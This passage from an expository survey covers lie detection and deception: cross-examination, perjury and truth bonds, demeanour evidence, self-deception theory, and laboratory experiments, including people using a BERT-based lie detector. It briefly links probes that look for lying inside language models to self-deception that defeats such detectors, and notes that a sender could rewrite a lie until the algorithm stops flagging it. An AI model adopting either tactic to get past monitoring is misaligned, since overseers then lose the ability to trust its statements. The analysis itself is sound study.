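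Even then, the improvement over having no cross-examination is only 0.6 percentage points. In a second example, where the available questions raise suspicion more easily than they dispel it, 76.0 percent of rulings are correct with redirect, slightly worse than with no questioning. The model also leaves out any penalty for hiding evidence. Such a penalty would make cross-examination more useful, because plaintiffs would have more to fear from exposure. The model's judge makes exactly the right allowance for hostile questioning, and cross-examination would be less useful with jurors who took every stumble at face value.

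### Asking the same question twice

Questioning can also catch a liar through her own contradictions. When a question is repeated, a liar has to remember what she made up, while an honest witness can recall what happened. *Communication with forgetful liars* (Jehiel, 2021) studies a sender who speaks more than once and cannot remember the content of an earlier lie. When she speaks again, she guesses what she said based on the lies that liars generally tell.

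A small example using these assumptions shows how powerful this can be. Suppose there are ten equally likely states, numbered 1 to 10, and the sender always wants the highest action. The receiver asks for the state twice. If the answers differ, he chooses action 1, and otherwise he chooses the average of the states he thinks possible. A liar will give the most common lie the second time, so her answers match only if she also gives it the first time.

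In one equilibrium, senders in states 1, 2 and 3 all lie by saying "10". The receiver responds to "10" by choosing 4, the average of those three states and 10. A sender in state 5 does better by telling the truth. She would like to claim 9 and be believed, but when asked a second time she would say "10", and the mismatch would expose her lie. If the receiver asked only once, he would learn nothing from senders' claims.

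Only 13 percent of senders lie if there are 100 states, and about 4 percent if there are 1,000. Because all the liars make the same claim, the receiver distrusts it, and he distrusts it more when fewer honest senders make it. Jehiel likewise finds conditions under which the receiver almost surely learns the full truth, though under other conditions several different lies can persist.

The result depends heavily on how the liar forgets. A witness will not contradict herself if she writes her story down, rehearses it with a lawyer, or can reconstruct her own reasoning. For example, a sender in state 2 might ask herself what someone in state 2 would have said, and arrive at the same lie. Jehiel rules out this kind of reconstruction by assuming that she considers the lies told in all states together.

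The model doesn't account for honest people also forgetting things. Their mistakes accumulate over a long examination, as false alarms do over many statements, so a single contradiction is weak evidence of lying. A cross-examiner who wants to discredit an honest witness still has an incentive to emphasize one.

### The expected penalty for perjury

A witness who lies under oath also risks being punished for perjury, but only if somebody discovers the lie, a prosecutor brings charges, and a court convicts. The expected penalty is the probability that all three happen, multiplied by the size of the punishment.

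Suppose 20 percent of lies are discovered, prosecutors pursue 5 percent of those, and 70 percent of prosecutions succeed. The probability of punishment is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.7, or 0.7 percent, so to deter lying the punishment must be at least about 143 times what the lie gains. A lie worth $10,000 would need a punishment as bad as losing $1.4 million. If wrongful convictions are negligible, this is the earlier condition, (q − r)F ≥ g, with q = 0.007.

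These probabilities are only illustrative. Lawyers generally regard perjury prosecutions as rare, but we can't work out the probability of punishment from the number of prosecutions because nobody knows how many witnesses lie. A hundred convictions a year would strongly deter lying if witnesses told a thousand lies a year, but would hardly deter it if they told a million.

The legal definition of perjury reduces the risk further. Prosecutors must usually prove that the witness knew her statement was false and that it mattered to the case. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had had one for about six months, but he did not mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because his answer was not literally false,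 and it held that the questioner should have pressed him further. Like a detector of literal falsehoods, perjury law therefore misses answers that are true but misleading, and it leaves them to be exposed by cross-examination.

The risk of being exposed in court can deter a witness from lying even without any prosecution. Suppose that her true testimony is worth T to her side, that one lie would add g, and that the judge will disbelieve all of it if he catches the lie. If cross-examination exposes 40 percent of lies, her testimony is worth 0.6 × (T + g) on average when she lies, which is less than T if g is less than two thirds of T. A witness therefore has good reason to be honest if she has a lot of true testimony to lose, but this risk doesn't deter one whose whole testimony is false.

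### Bonds and the sorting of witnesses

Robert Cooter and Winand Emons proposed a replacement for perjury law in *Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts* (2004). The witness deposits money when she testifies and forfeits it if later events show that her testimony was wrong. The court doesn't have to prove that she meant to mislead. For example, an expert might testify that a company is worth $50 million, and its sale price a year later could show how accurate she was.

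Suppose that being believed is worth $10,000 to a witness. Later events contradict false testimony 30 percent of the time, and they wrongly appear to contradict true testimony 5 percent of the time. If a witness posts a $40,000 bond and forfeits it when her testimony appears false, a liar expects to lose $12,000 and so won't post one, while an honest witness expects to lose $2,000 and will post one. If bonds are voluntary, a witness who refuses to post one gives the court a reason to doubt her.

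A bond is easier to collect than a fine and needs no criminal trial, so a witness who testifies falsely can be much more likely to pay. But many disputed facts, such as what two people said in private, never become clearer. A bystander who gains nothing from the case would not risk $2,000 to testify unless someone compensated her. Witnesses would also lose the bond for honest mistakes, which would encourage experts to hedge.

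A perjury penalty works by making the same testimony cost a liar more than it costs an honest witness. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico argues that this difference can make evidence useful even when everyone still testifies. Suppose a driver can avoid a $10,000 judgment by testifying that she was sober. The expected cost of this testimony, including the risk of a penalty, is $1,000 if it is true and $4,000 if it is false. Sober and drunk drivers will all say they were sober, so the court learns nothing from the testimony. But the expected cost is $3,000 higher for drunk drivers, which gives people a reason not to drive drunk. On this view, a perjury penalty can be worthwhile because it discourages drunk driving, even if it never stops anyone from lying.

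In *Detection Avoidance* (2006), Sanchirico points out that heavier penalties also lead wrongdoers to spend more on hiding what they did, which limits this reasoning. If a larger penalty made drivers destroy evidence that would have exposed them, it could lower the chance of detection enough to undo much of its own effect.

### Can a court see that a witness is lying?

Judges and jurors also watch how witnesses behave. In *R. v. N.S.* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether a woman could testify in a niqab, which covers most of the face. The majority accepted that seeing a witness's face helps the court judge her credibility and helps lawyers cross-examine her. Courts had long assumed this, and the majority found that the evidence before it was not enough to reject the assumption.

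Psychological research gives this assumption little support. *Demeanor* (1991), by Olin Guy Wellborn, reviewed the experiments and concluded that ordinary people cannot use a witness's appearance and manner effectively to decide whether to believe her. Some studies found that people who read a transcript judged more accurately than people who watched the witness. Later research on how well people spot lies has not overturned this conclusion. During the COVID-19 pandemic, courts had to decide whether witnesses could wear masks. Julia Simon-Kerr's *Unmasking Demeanor* (2020) argued that the courts were protecting a source of information that had never been reliable.

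Some judges now agree. In the 2018 asylum case *SS (Sri Lanka)*, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales warned that demeanour is usually an unreliable guide to whether a witness is telling the truth. It preferred to ask whether the witness's account was consistent with itself, with other evidence and with what was likely to have happened.

One reply is that experiments leave out the conditions of a trial, since their subjects usually have little to lose and no skilled lawyer challenges them. A liar in court faces much more pressure and may show it. But an honest witness with a lot at stake also faces pressure, so r could rise along with q. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge whom Fluet and Lanzi quote, said that a skilful cross-examiner uses tricks "to make a truthful witness look like a liar".

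A better defence of cross-examination is that the questions can bring out contradictions, gaps in what the witness knew, and documents that don't fit her story, all of which a judge could assess from a transcript without seeing her testify. Richard Posner, another judge whom Fluet and Lanzi quote, emphasised that the prospect of such questions deters some people from giving misleading evidence or from testifying at all. If so, counting only the lies exposed in court would underestimate the value of cross-examination. But it may also deter honest witnesses, which was one of the objections to cross-examining students who report sexual assaults on American campuses.

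The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the greatest legal engine ever invented for discovering truth, but he also warned that a lawyer could use it to make the truth look false. The legal historian John Langbein dismissed the praise as "nothing more than an article of faith", and the law and society scholar Richard Lempert noted that courts and commentators usually cite Wigmore instead of evidence for the claim.

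Some evidence suggests that unexpected questions help expose liars. In a 2009 experiment by Aldert Vrij and colleagues, pairs of people had either eaten lunch together in a restaurant or only pretended to have done so. Interviewers questioned each person separately. Answers to predictable questions did not distinguish liars from honest pairs, but comparing partners' responses to unexpected requests, such as drawing the restaurant's layout, correctly classified up to 80 percent of pairs. The experiment is weaker evidence for trials as courts usually run them, because lawyers prepare their witnesses for the questions they expect the other side to ask.

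## Self-deception as a response to lie detection

Many lie detectors look for a mismatch between what someone says and what she believes. A polygraph examiner looks for signs of strain in a person who knows that her answer is false, and a juror watches a witness's face for similar signs. Researchers hope that probes can find a similar mismatch inside a language model. A speaker who sincerely believes a false claim shows no such mismatch when she makes it. Here a lie means a statement that the speaker disbelieves, so she isn't lying.

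Self-deception does not protect a speaker from checks on the facts. A mechanic finds a worn gearbox whether or not the seller knows about it. A witness who has talked herself into a false story is safe from a perjury conviction, but she would still forfeit Cooter and Emons's bond.

### What a false belief is worth

Suppose that a false claim earns the speaker g if nobody flags it and nothing if somebody does. The detector flags lies with probability q and never flags a sincere statement. A known lie then earns (1 − q)g on average. If the speaker comes to believe the claim, she always gets g, but she also pays a cost c, because she will act on the false belief. A car owner who has convinced herself that the gearbox is sound may put off a repair or turn down a fair offer. Self-deception pays if g − c is more than (1 − q)g, or

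qg > c

If g is $1,000 and c is $300, self-deception is worthwhile only when the detector catches more than 30 percent of lies. A better detector therefore makes self-deception worthwhile for more people.

Self-deception can undo much of the detector's benefit. Suppose 100 sellers each make a false claim, buyers believe every unflagged claim, and the sellers' costs of self-deception are spread evenly between 0 and g.

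| Detection rate q | Sellers who believe their claim | Sellers who lie | False claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a detector that catches 80 percent of lies stops no more false claims than one that catches 20 percent, and a perfect detector stops none. This result depends on how costly false beliefs are. If the costs ran from 0 to 2g, half of the sellers would never deceive themselves, and a better detector would always stop more false claims, up to a total of 50.

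Penalties also encourage self-deception. If every flag costs the speaker F and the detector flags sincere statements with probability r, the condition becomes

(q − r)(g + F) > c

With q = 0.6, r = 0 and F = 2g, telling a known lie lowers the speaker's payoff by 0.8g on average, so she won't tell one. But if believing the claim lowers her payoff by only 0.3g, she does better by believing it than by admitting the truth.

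If fact-checking independently exposes a share f of all false claims, sincere or not, the benefit of self-deception falls from qg to (1 − f)qg.

The condition is better read as a claim about which habits of mind natural selection or long experience would favour. Nobody could use it to choose a belief, because she would have to know the truth to do the calculation.

### Trivers's hypothesis

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception helps animals deceive others. If animals gain by deceiving each other, selection favours those that can spot deception. That in turn favours deceivers that keep the truth from themselves, because they show no signs of knowing it.

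von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, developed this into a full psychological theory and added two further advantages. A self-deceiver avoids the mental effort of lying, and people may punish her less if they discover that what she said was false. Both advantages mean that self-deception can pay at a lower detection rate. They also argued that people who overrate themselves can display more confidence than they should, which helps them socially.

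Von Hippel and Trivers argue that one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived because parts of the mind can hold different information. For example, a person may have an unconscious memory that contradicts her conscious one. Self-deception would do her less harm if the hidden memory still guided some of her decisions, but a detector that could reach that memory could find the mismatch. Someone who retained no trace of the truth would be safe from any such detector, but would suffer the full harm of being wrong.

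The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran objected that this cost outweighs the benefit. *Self-deception in an Evolutionary Game* (Byrne and Kurland, 2001) examined the dispute using the hawk–dove game, in which two animals compete for food and each either fights or gives way. In the paper's version, one part of each player's mind assesses what it could gain from a contest and another part assesses what it could lose. Types of player differ in how they settle conflicts between the two parts. The players display to each other, revise their beliefs and then decide whether to fight. The self-deceiving types did better than the type that did not deceive itself.

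A calculation, not from their paper, shows when this could happen. Suppose the food is worth 2, the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth 6, and each side is equally likely to win. Each player then loses 2 on average in a fight. If a confident display makes the opponent give way 70 percent of the time, a player who believes in her own strength, and so fights in the other 30 percent of cases, gains 0.8 on average. A conscious bluffer who gives herself away half of the time wins the food only 35 percent of the time, but she can retreat from every fight, so she gains 0.7. If the display worked only 60 percent of the time, the self-deceiver would gain 0.4 and the bluffer 0.6. Whether self-deception does better than bluffing therefore depends on how strongly displays affect opponents, one of the parameters that Byrne and Kurland varied.

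Ramírez and Marshall, in *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs*, model self-deception more simply, as deciding with a biased estimate of a probability. They find that it can succeed even when nobody is deceiving anyone else. If so, the existence of overconfidence is weak evidence that it evolved to defeat lie detection.

### Is human lie detection good enough?

*Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (Vrij, 2011), one of several commentaries published with von Hippel and Trivers's article, objects that the article gives no evidence for its claim that people are quite good at detecting lies, and that the available research contradicts it. If people are bad at detecting lies, liars have little need for self-deception to avoid being caught.

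A rough estimate from the condition above suggests that Vrij's objection weakens the hypothesis but does not refute it. Suppose that people judge 54 percent of statements correctly, about what experiments find, and that half of the statements are lies. Then q − r is only 0.08. Without a penalty for being caught, self-deception would be worthwhile only if its harm to the liar were less than 8 percent of the gain from the lie. With a penalty nine times the gain, it would be worthwhile if the harm were anything up to 80 percent of the gain. Penalties that large may have been common in small groups whose members depended on each other for years. Such people may also have known each other well enough to spot lies more often than strangers do in a laboratory.

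Gangestad (2011), in *Understanding self-deception demands a co-evolutionary framework*, pointed out that audiences should have evolved too, and should resist the claims that self-deception makes more convincing. The used-car market shows what such resistance could look like. With q = 0.6, 80 false claims got through, and the buyer's belief after an unflagged "good" was 0.56. If 50 of the 200 owners of bad cars sincerely believed their cars were good, 110 false claims would get through, the buyer's belief would fall to 0.48, and he would stop buying. Widespread self-deception can therefore destroy the trust that makes it profitable. It can still spread up to that point, because one more sincere owner hardly changes what buyers believe.

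There may also be easier ways to avoid detection than self-deception. Dunning (2011), in *Get thee to a laboratory*, suggested that people deceive others better by not caring about the truth. A seller who never looks under the bonnet can say that the engine is fine without contradicting anything she knows. Humphrey (2011), in *It takes a thief to catch a thief*, pointed out a disadvantage of self-deception that von Hippel and Trivers had missed. People who can't see their own deceit are likely to be worse at detecting other people's.

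### Is it really self-deception?

Vrij also argued that people who believe their own stories are not lying, so self-deception can't make them better liars. This is partly a matter of definition, since the listener ends up with the same false belief whether or not we call the speaker a liar.

Kurzban (2011), in *Two problems with "self-deception"*, accepted that being wrong can be strategically useful, but doubted that there is a single "self" to deceive. If the mind consists of many specialised parts, the part that talks to other people may simply lack some information, much as a press secretary can sincerely deny something her colleagues have not told her. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier made a similar objection in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, and suggested that overconfidence may backfire in the long run.

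In *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that self-deception requires two representations, one accurate and one inaccurate. An inaccurate belief alone is just a mistake. He also argued that self-deception is useful only when an audience is trying to detect deception. If people would benefit from taking more risks, for example, they could evolve a greater willingness to act without also evolving a false estimate of their chances. Because self-deception requires both representations, an experiment that finds overconfidence must also show that the person still has the accurate information before it can count as finding self-deception.

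### Evidence that people persuade themselves

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 people an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face interviews, that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of having been among the top two in their group. The experimenters paid them for accuracy, so people who merely planned to exaggerate to the employers had no reason to exaggerate in these estimates.

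| | Expecting to persuade | Not expecting to |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (288 people) | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Follow-up (400 people) | 60.8% | 54.4% |

The difference in the main experiment was only just significant (p = 0.049), and it is not significant at the 5 percent level without one control group member who put the chance at 5 percent. The follow-up provides stronger evidence (p = 0.006). It also tested for other motives, such as reducing guilt about lying or wanting to seem consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence for them.

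Half of the participants were in the top two of their group, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50 percent. The control groups were therefore overconfident too, by 7.8 points in the main experiment and 4.4 in the follow-up. The prospect of persuading someone accounts for about a third of the other group's overconfidence in the main experiment and three fifths in the follow-up. The rest may have another cause, such as the pleasure of thinking well of oneself, although it could also be a habit of people who often need to impress others.

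Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others. When participants could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that made good news more likely.

The same bias appeared when people judged somebody else. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017), 306 people watched short videos of a man called Mark and then wrote about him. Some could earn a bonus for convincing readers that he was likeable, and others for convincing them that he was not. The videos went from good behaviour to bad, or from bad to good, and people could stop watching whenever they liked. According to Scientific American, people who had to make Mark look good stopped sooner if the flattering videos came first. They also ended up with a higher opinion of him.

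This is biased learning, but it might not meet Pinker's standard, because people who stopped watching early never saw the evidence against their view. In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, Zhang and Rand (2024) examine whether such changes in belief are self-deception.

Debating competitions provide a test outside the laboratory. Organisers assign debaters to sides at random, so any resulting difference in beliefs between the two sides must come from the assignment. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) found that debaters' factual beliefs moved towards their assigned side and that they became more confident in its case. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after debaters had heard both sides argue for an hour, and also when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. The 2019 version of the study also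 reported that debaters became more willing to donate to causes that fitted their side, a result not mentioned in the published abstract.

Debaters have little reason to worry about being caught lying, since everyone knows they did not choose their side. Their self-persuasion fits Trivers's hypothesis if people deceive themselves automatically, but it could equally come from spending time thinking of arguments for one side.

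### Evidence that it makes them more persuasive, or harder to catch

To test whether confidence helps, an experimenter has to change it without changing the person's ability. Schwardmann and van der Weele did this by giving contestants unreliable feedback before the interviews. Each saw a coloured ball that had a 75 percent chance of correctly indicating whether they had been in the top two. Chance therefore made some contestants more confident than others with the same result. Each contestant then told four employers, in one scripted sentence, how likely they were to have been in the top two, and the employers earned more for judging correctly.

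A contestant who privately became one percentage point more confident got an evaluation 0.32 points higher on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The effect was still 0.29 points among contestants who stated the same number, so the employers seem to have responded to voice or manner as well as words. Soldà and colleagues likewise report that the extra confidence made people more persuasive. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, writers with more favourable opinions of Mark wrote more convincing essays supporting him, but they had mostly watched him behave well, so they may have had better material.

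The benefit is small, however. If the extra confidence from expecting to persuade someone had the same effect as confidence from good news, it would have raised a contestant's evaluation by only 1.3 points in the main experiment, or by 2 points using the larger effect from the follow-up.

Being more convincing is also different from being harder to catch in a lie, since a contestant who got good news and sounded confident had no lie to hide. Schwardmann and van der Weele came closer to testing the detection hypothesis by giving some employers a short tutorial on signs of lying. They expected confidence to matter more with these employers, in line with the condition qg > c if the training raised q. Instead, one extra point of confidence lowered the evaluation by an estimated 0.25 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The tutorial may have drawn employers' attention away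 from the signs of confidence they would normally have trusted, or it may not have made them better at spotting lies. The result does not support the idea that sincere belief is most valuable against a listener who is looking for lies.

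## How people behave in laboratory games with lie detection

The theory takes the detection rate q and the false-alarm rate r as given. Experimenters have measured the rates people achieve unaided and also set the detection rate themselves to see how senders respond.

### How well people detect lies unaided

In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which about 24,000 people judged whether others were lying, without special training or equipment. On average, these people were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They judged 47 percent of lies and 39 percent of true statements to be lies, so q was 0.47 and r was 0.39. With rates like these, a penalty on every flag would have to be at least 12.5 times the gain from a lie to deter it.

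The communication researcher Timothy Levine uses truth-default theory to explain why people are reluctant to call others liars. According to the theory, as described in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), people assume that what they hear is true unless something, such as a contradiction, makes them suspicious. This habit is sensible where lies are rare. If one statement in ten were a lie, someone who believed everything would be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Bond and DePaulo's judges.

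Most of these studies told people when to lie and gave them little reason to do it well. Belot and van de Ven (2016), in *How private is private information?*, let people decide whether to lie and paid them for success. They recruited 310 students in Amsterdam, half as sellers and half as buyers. Each seller drew a card, equally likely to be red or black, then met buyers face to face and recommended a colour. The seller earned €20 if the buyer chose red, and the buyer earned €20 for choosing the card's colour. Sellers with a black card recommended red 89 percent of the time.

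Buyers rejected the recommendation "red" 50 percent of the time when it was a lie and 38 percent of the time when it was true. This 12-point difference is a little larger than the 8 points in Bond and DePaulo's review. The difference was 19 points in the quarter of decisions about which buyers felt most confident.

In half of the rounds, buyers could also question the seller for 90 seconds, but this made almost no difference. The gap between lies and true statements was 10 to 14 points without questions and 9 to 14 points with them. The buyers were students questioning strangers about a card or a holiday package, so the result is weak evidence about questioning by a lawyer who has studied the documents.

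Sellers who persuaded many buyers in one half of the session tended to do so again in the other half (correlation 0.24). Buyers who judged well in the first half did no better than others in the second. Detection therefore seems to depend more on the sender than on the receiver. A model with a single detection probability q for all senders leaves out this difference between senders, and people who choose to make a living by lying presumably have a low q.

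### Experiments that set the detection rate

*Punishing liars* (Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego, 2018) came closest to testing the basic condition for deterrence, (q − r)F ≥ g. In its game, a sender knew what each of three options would pay and told a receiver which one would earn the receiver the most. If the receiver accepted false advice, he later learned of the lie with a probability the experimenters had announced. He could then cut the sender's payoff to €2 at no cost to himself. The detector never flagged an honest sender as a liar.

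Each sender chose a message for three sets of payoffs. Compared with honest advice that the receiver accepted, the most profitable lie earned the sender €1 or €10 more and cost the receiver €1 or €10. The treatment without punishment had 72 senders, and each of the others had 30 to 32. The table shows the share who gave honest advice. The figures for the three lower detection rates follow from the paper's regression results.

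| Detection rate | Gain €1, receiver loses €1 | Gain €1, receiver loses €10 | Gain €10, receiver loses €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, no punishment | 31% | 38% | 14% |
| 100% | 87% | 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 88% | 78% | 66% |
| 25% | 57% | 40% | 23% |
| 10% | 77% | 67% | 27% |

If receivers accepted every message and punished every lie they discovered, a sender who cared only about money would lie for €1 when the detection rate was below 25 percent, and for €10 when it was below 77 percent. Some receivers rejected messages, which lowers these thresholds, and some chose not to punish, which raises them. Yet two thirds of senders declined to lie for €10 when the detection rate was 50 percent, and about three quarters declined to lie for €1 when it was 10 percent. Behnk and colleagues suggest that people dislike the thought of punishment itself, or give too much weight to small probabilities.

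They conclude that monitoring can be reduced a lot without making people much less honest. This fits the small lies better than the large ones, since the share of senders who resisted the €10 fell from 70 to 27 percent. They also find that 25 percent detection works worse than 10 percent, but this is probably due to chance. In a simple test, the difference between those two treatments is significant for only one of the three sets of payoffs, and all three comparisons come from the same 60 people.

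The risk of exposure can reduce lying even without punishment. *Punishment and disclosure probabilities in an experimental deception game* (2017), an earlier version of the study, cites the same team's finding that a 50 percent chance of exposure reduced lying when the sender would gain little and the receiver would lose a lot.

Detecting every lie can also fail to make senders more honest. In experiments that Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Marc Vorsatz published in 2007 and 2009, pairs played 50 rounds and the receiver always found out whether the sender had lied. He could then punish her by reducing both their earnings for the round to zero. The possibility of punishment made receivers more trusting but did not make senders more honest. An obvious explanation is that punishing cost the receiver his own earnings. Behnk and colleagues' review of such experiments finds that punishment tends to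 fail when it is expensive for the punisher or mild for the liar. In the 2007 study, the people willing to pay to punish liars also told the truth more often than theory predicts, so the threat may have come mainly from people who would have been fairly honest without it.

In all these experiments the receiver learned of the lie after he had acted, so a flag could lead to punishment but could not change his decision. Much of the theory concerns flags that the receiver sees before he acts. Samad and Rentschler's experiment is the closest test of Min and Ederer's prediction that a committed sender lies more as detection improves, and it did not find this increase.

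No laboratory experiment appears to have tested Balbuzanov's model, in which a detection rate of a few percent can keep every sender honest. In a laboratory some senders would lie, and receivers would probably find that most flagged messages were small exaggerations, which do not warrant the harsh response that his result depends on.

### Lies that the evidence cannot contradict

Senders in Behnk and colleagues' experiment could not influence their chance of being caught, but those in Tergiman and Villeval (2021), *The Way People Lie in Markets*, could do so by choosing which lie to tell. A project manager looked at three cards, each of which had a 50 percent chance of showing a star, and reported a number of stars to an investor. The investor decided whether to invest, and then both saw one of the cards, picked at random. If it showed a star, the investment succeeded.

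A manager with no stars who claimed three was certain to be exposed, because all her cards were blank. If she claimed two, nothing could prove her wrong, because a manager who really had two stars also had one blank card. The manager earned 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 if not. The investor had 100 tokens, which became 300 if the investment succeeded and 30 if it failed.

The experiment had 162 participants in Lyon and ran for 27 rounds. Some managers met a randomly chosen investor each round, while others kept the same one throughout. For managers who lied at least once, the table shows how often they told each lie when their cards made it possible.

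| Lie | Chance of exposure | Changing investors | Same investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims 3 stars, has 0 | 100% | 28% | 1% |
| Claims 3 stars, has 1 | 67% | 31% | 3% |
| Claims 3 stars, has 2 | 33% | 42% | 17% |
| Claims 1 or 2 stars, has fewer | 0% | 52% | 47% |

Managers who kept the same investor had good reason to avoid being caught in a lie. In the next round, the investor invested 16 percent of the time after a blank card that proved a lie, compared with 63 percent after one that proved nothing. When the investor changed between rounds, the difference was small and not significant.

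When managers kept the same investor, detectable lies nearly disappeared, and the share of all announcements that were false fell from 50 to 31 percent. Managers with no stars admitted it 57 percent of the time, up from 30 percent. Tergiman and Villeval describe this as replacing detectable lies with deniable ones, but their figures suggest something a little more favourable to reputation, because deniable lies did not become significantly more or less common.

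The deniable lies still left some evidence. A blank card after a claim of two stars is twice as likely if the manager has only one star as if the claim is true. Managers with a fixed investor also claimed two or three stars 72 percent of the time, although chance would produce such hands only half of the time. Investors became somewhat less willing to act on two-star claims as the rounds went by, but a suspicious run of announcements had no clear effect on their decisions. They punished proven lies but largely ignored statistical evidence, which is a disadvantage when detection is weak, because an accumulation of doubtful cases is then often the only sign of a liar.

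Reputation did not raise investors' earnings, which were about 154 tokens per round with a fixed manager and 152 with changing ones. They would have earned about 165 if they had known the truth, and a separate group whose managers could not communicate earned 137. So although almost a third of the announcements were false, they still gave investors more than half of the gain that full honesty would have. Lying also did limited harm in this game because investing was profitable on average unless the manager had no stars. Managers might have lied less if investors had had more at stake.

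Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, let receivers check only part of what the sender reported. The sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and reported both numbers. She wanted the receiver to accept her hand, and he wanted to accept only if the total was at least 11. He could see one of the cards before deciding. In one treatment he chose which card to look at, and in the other the sender chose.

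In the receiver's best equilibrium, he sees the higher card and accepts if it is at least 7. This rule is right for 66 of the 81 possible hands, compared with 45 if he rejects everything. He cannot do much better because he learns little about one card by confirming the other. Suppose a sender reports 7 and 4, and the 7 turns out to be true. If senders with bad hands exaggerate just enough to reach 11, the other card is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the hand is good only a quarter of the time.

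When senders chose which card to show, they nearly always showed the higher one, but receivers used this information poorly and earned less than they could have. When receivers chose the card, both sides played further from the equilibrium, yet receivers earned about the same. Burdea and colleagues conclude that an employer may lose nothing by letting applicants choose which skills to demonstrate. However, a successful demonstration is no evidence about the skills an applicant didn't choose.

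### Polygraph results and later cheating

A lie detector's verdict might also change how people behave after the test. *The lie deflator* reports three studies in which people could cheat for money before and after a mock polygraph test whose verdict was random. In one study, people cheated less afterwards whether the verdict was "deception indicated" or "no deception indicated". In another, taking the test without hearing a verdict did not reduce cheating.

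When the third study removed the polygraph's role as a reminder of morality, the verdict no longer affected how much people cheated. This suggests that the verdict had worked by reminding people to behave well, not by changing how likely they thought they were to be caught. If so, a machine that gave random verdicts would reduce cheating just as much, at least until people learned that the verdicts were random.

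When they cheated again, cheats who had passed a lie detection test showed less physical arousal than those who had failed. Because polygraphs measure this arousal, passing one test might make a liar harder to catch with the next. Two polygraph tests may therefore provide less evidence than two independent checks would.

### People who use lie-detection algorithms

Von Schenk and colleagues studied what happens when receivers can consult a detector more accurate than they are. They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a reader believed the false one. They then trained Google's BERT language model to tell them apart. It flagged 81 percent of the false statements and 47 percent of the true ones as lies.

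Another 2,040 people each judged one statement and earned £0.50 for a correct answer. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the author a bonus. Some never saw the algorithm's prediction, some always saw it, and some could buy it for £0.05. The detection and false-alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's figures for accusations and their accuracy.

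| Who judged | Detection rate q | False-alarm rate r | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no algorithm | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| People who always saw the prediction | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| People who could buy the prediction | 33% | 31% | 51% |
| The algorithm alone | 81% | 47% | 67% |

Without the algorithm, people accused only 19 percent of authors of lying, and their accusations were no more accurate than chance. Those who always saw the algorithm's prediction caught more than twice as many lies, with hardly any more false accusations. They would have been right even more often if they had copied the algorithm, but they accused only 40 percent of the authors it flagged.

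About a third of the people who could buy the prediction did so. When the algorithm classified a statement as false, 85 percent of buyers accused the author of lying, and they acted on many of its false alarms. Compared with people who had no algorithm, the whole group that could buy the prediction caught 17 more lies in every hundred but also accused 8 more honest authors in every hundred. In a fourth group, people could ask for the prediction but never received it. Those who asked did not accuse significantly more often than those who didn't, so buyers were probably not just suspicious people looking for support.

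Senders could not choose whether to lie, so the experiment shows only how readers respond. We can estimate what senders would have gained from lying if they had been free to choose and had earned £2 whenever a reader believed them. A lie would have earned £1.69 on average and a true statement £1.55 when readers had no algorithm. A lie would have earned £1.26 and a true statement £1.52 when readers always saw the algorithm's prediction. The two would have earned almost the same when readers could buy the prediction. Senders would therefore have had a clear reason to be honest only when every reader saw the prediction.

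That estimate assumes senders would keep writing the same way. A sender who knew about the algorithm could try several versions of a lie and submit one that it didn't flag. A flag would also be weaker evidence of a lie where lies are rarer. If one statement in ten were a lie, only 16 percent of flagged statements would be lies.

The timing of a flag affects how much people rely on it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed people clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants talk and then secretly choose to split or steal the prize money. Algorithms predicted the contestants' choices better than viewers did. Viewers relied on an algorithm's flags significantly more when they saw the flags before the clip than after it, when they had already formed an opinion. In the models, by contrast, a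 rational receiver reaches the same belief whatever order the evidence comes in.

### Where behaviour departs from the theory

If nobody can detect a lie and lying pays, a selfish sender always lies. Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. About 39 percent seemed to report honestly, and about a fifth lied to get the highest payment. Another fifth lied but claimed less than the maximum, although a bigger lie was no riskier. The experimenters could not tell which individuals had lied, so they estimated these shares by comparing the group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

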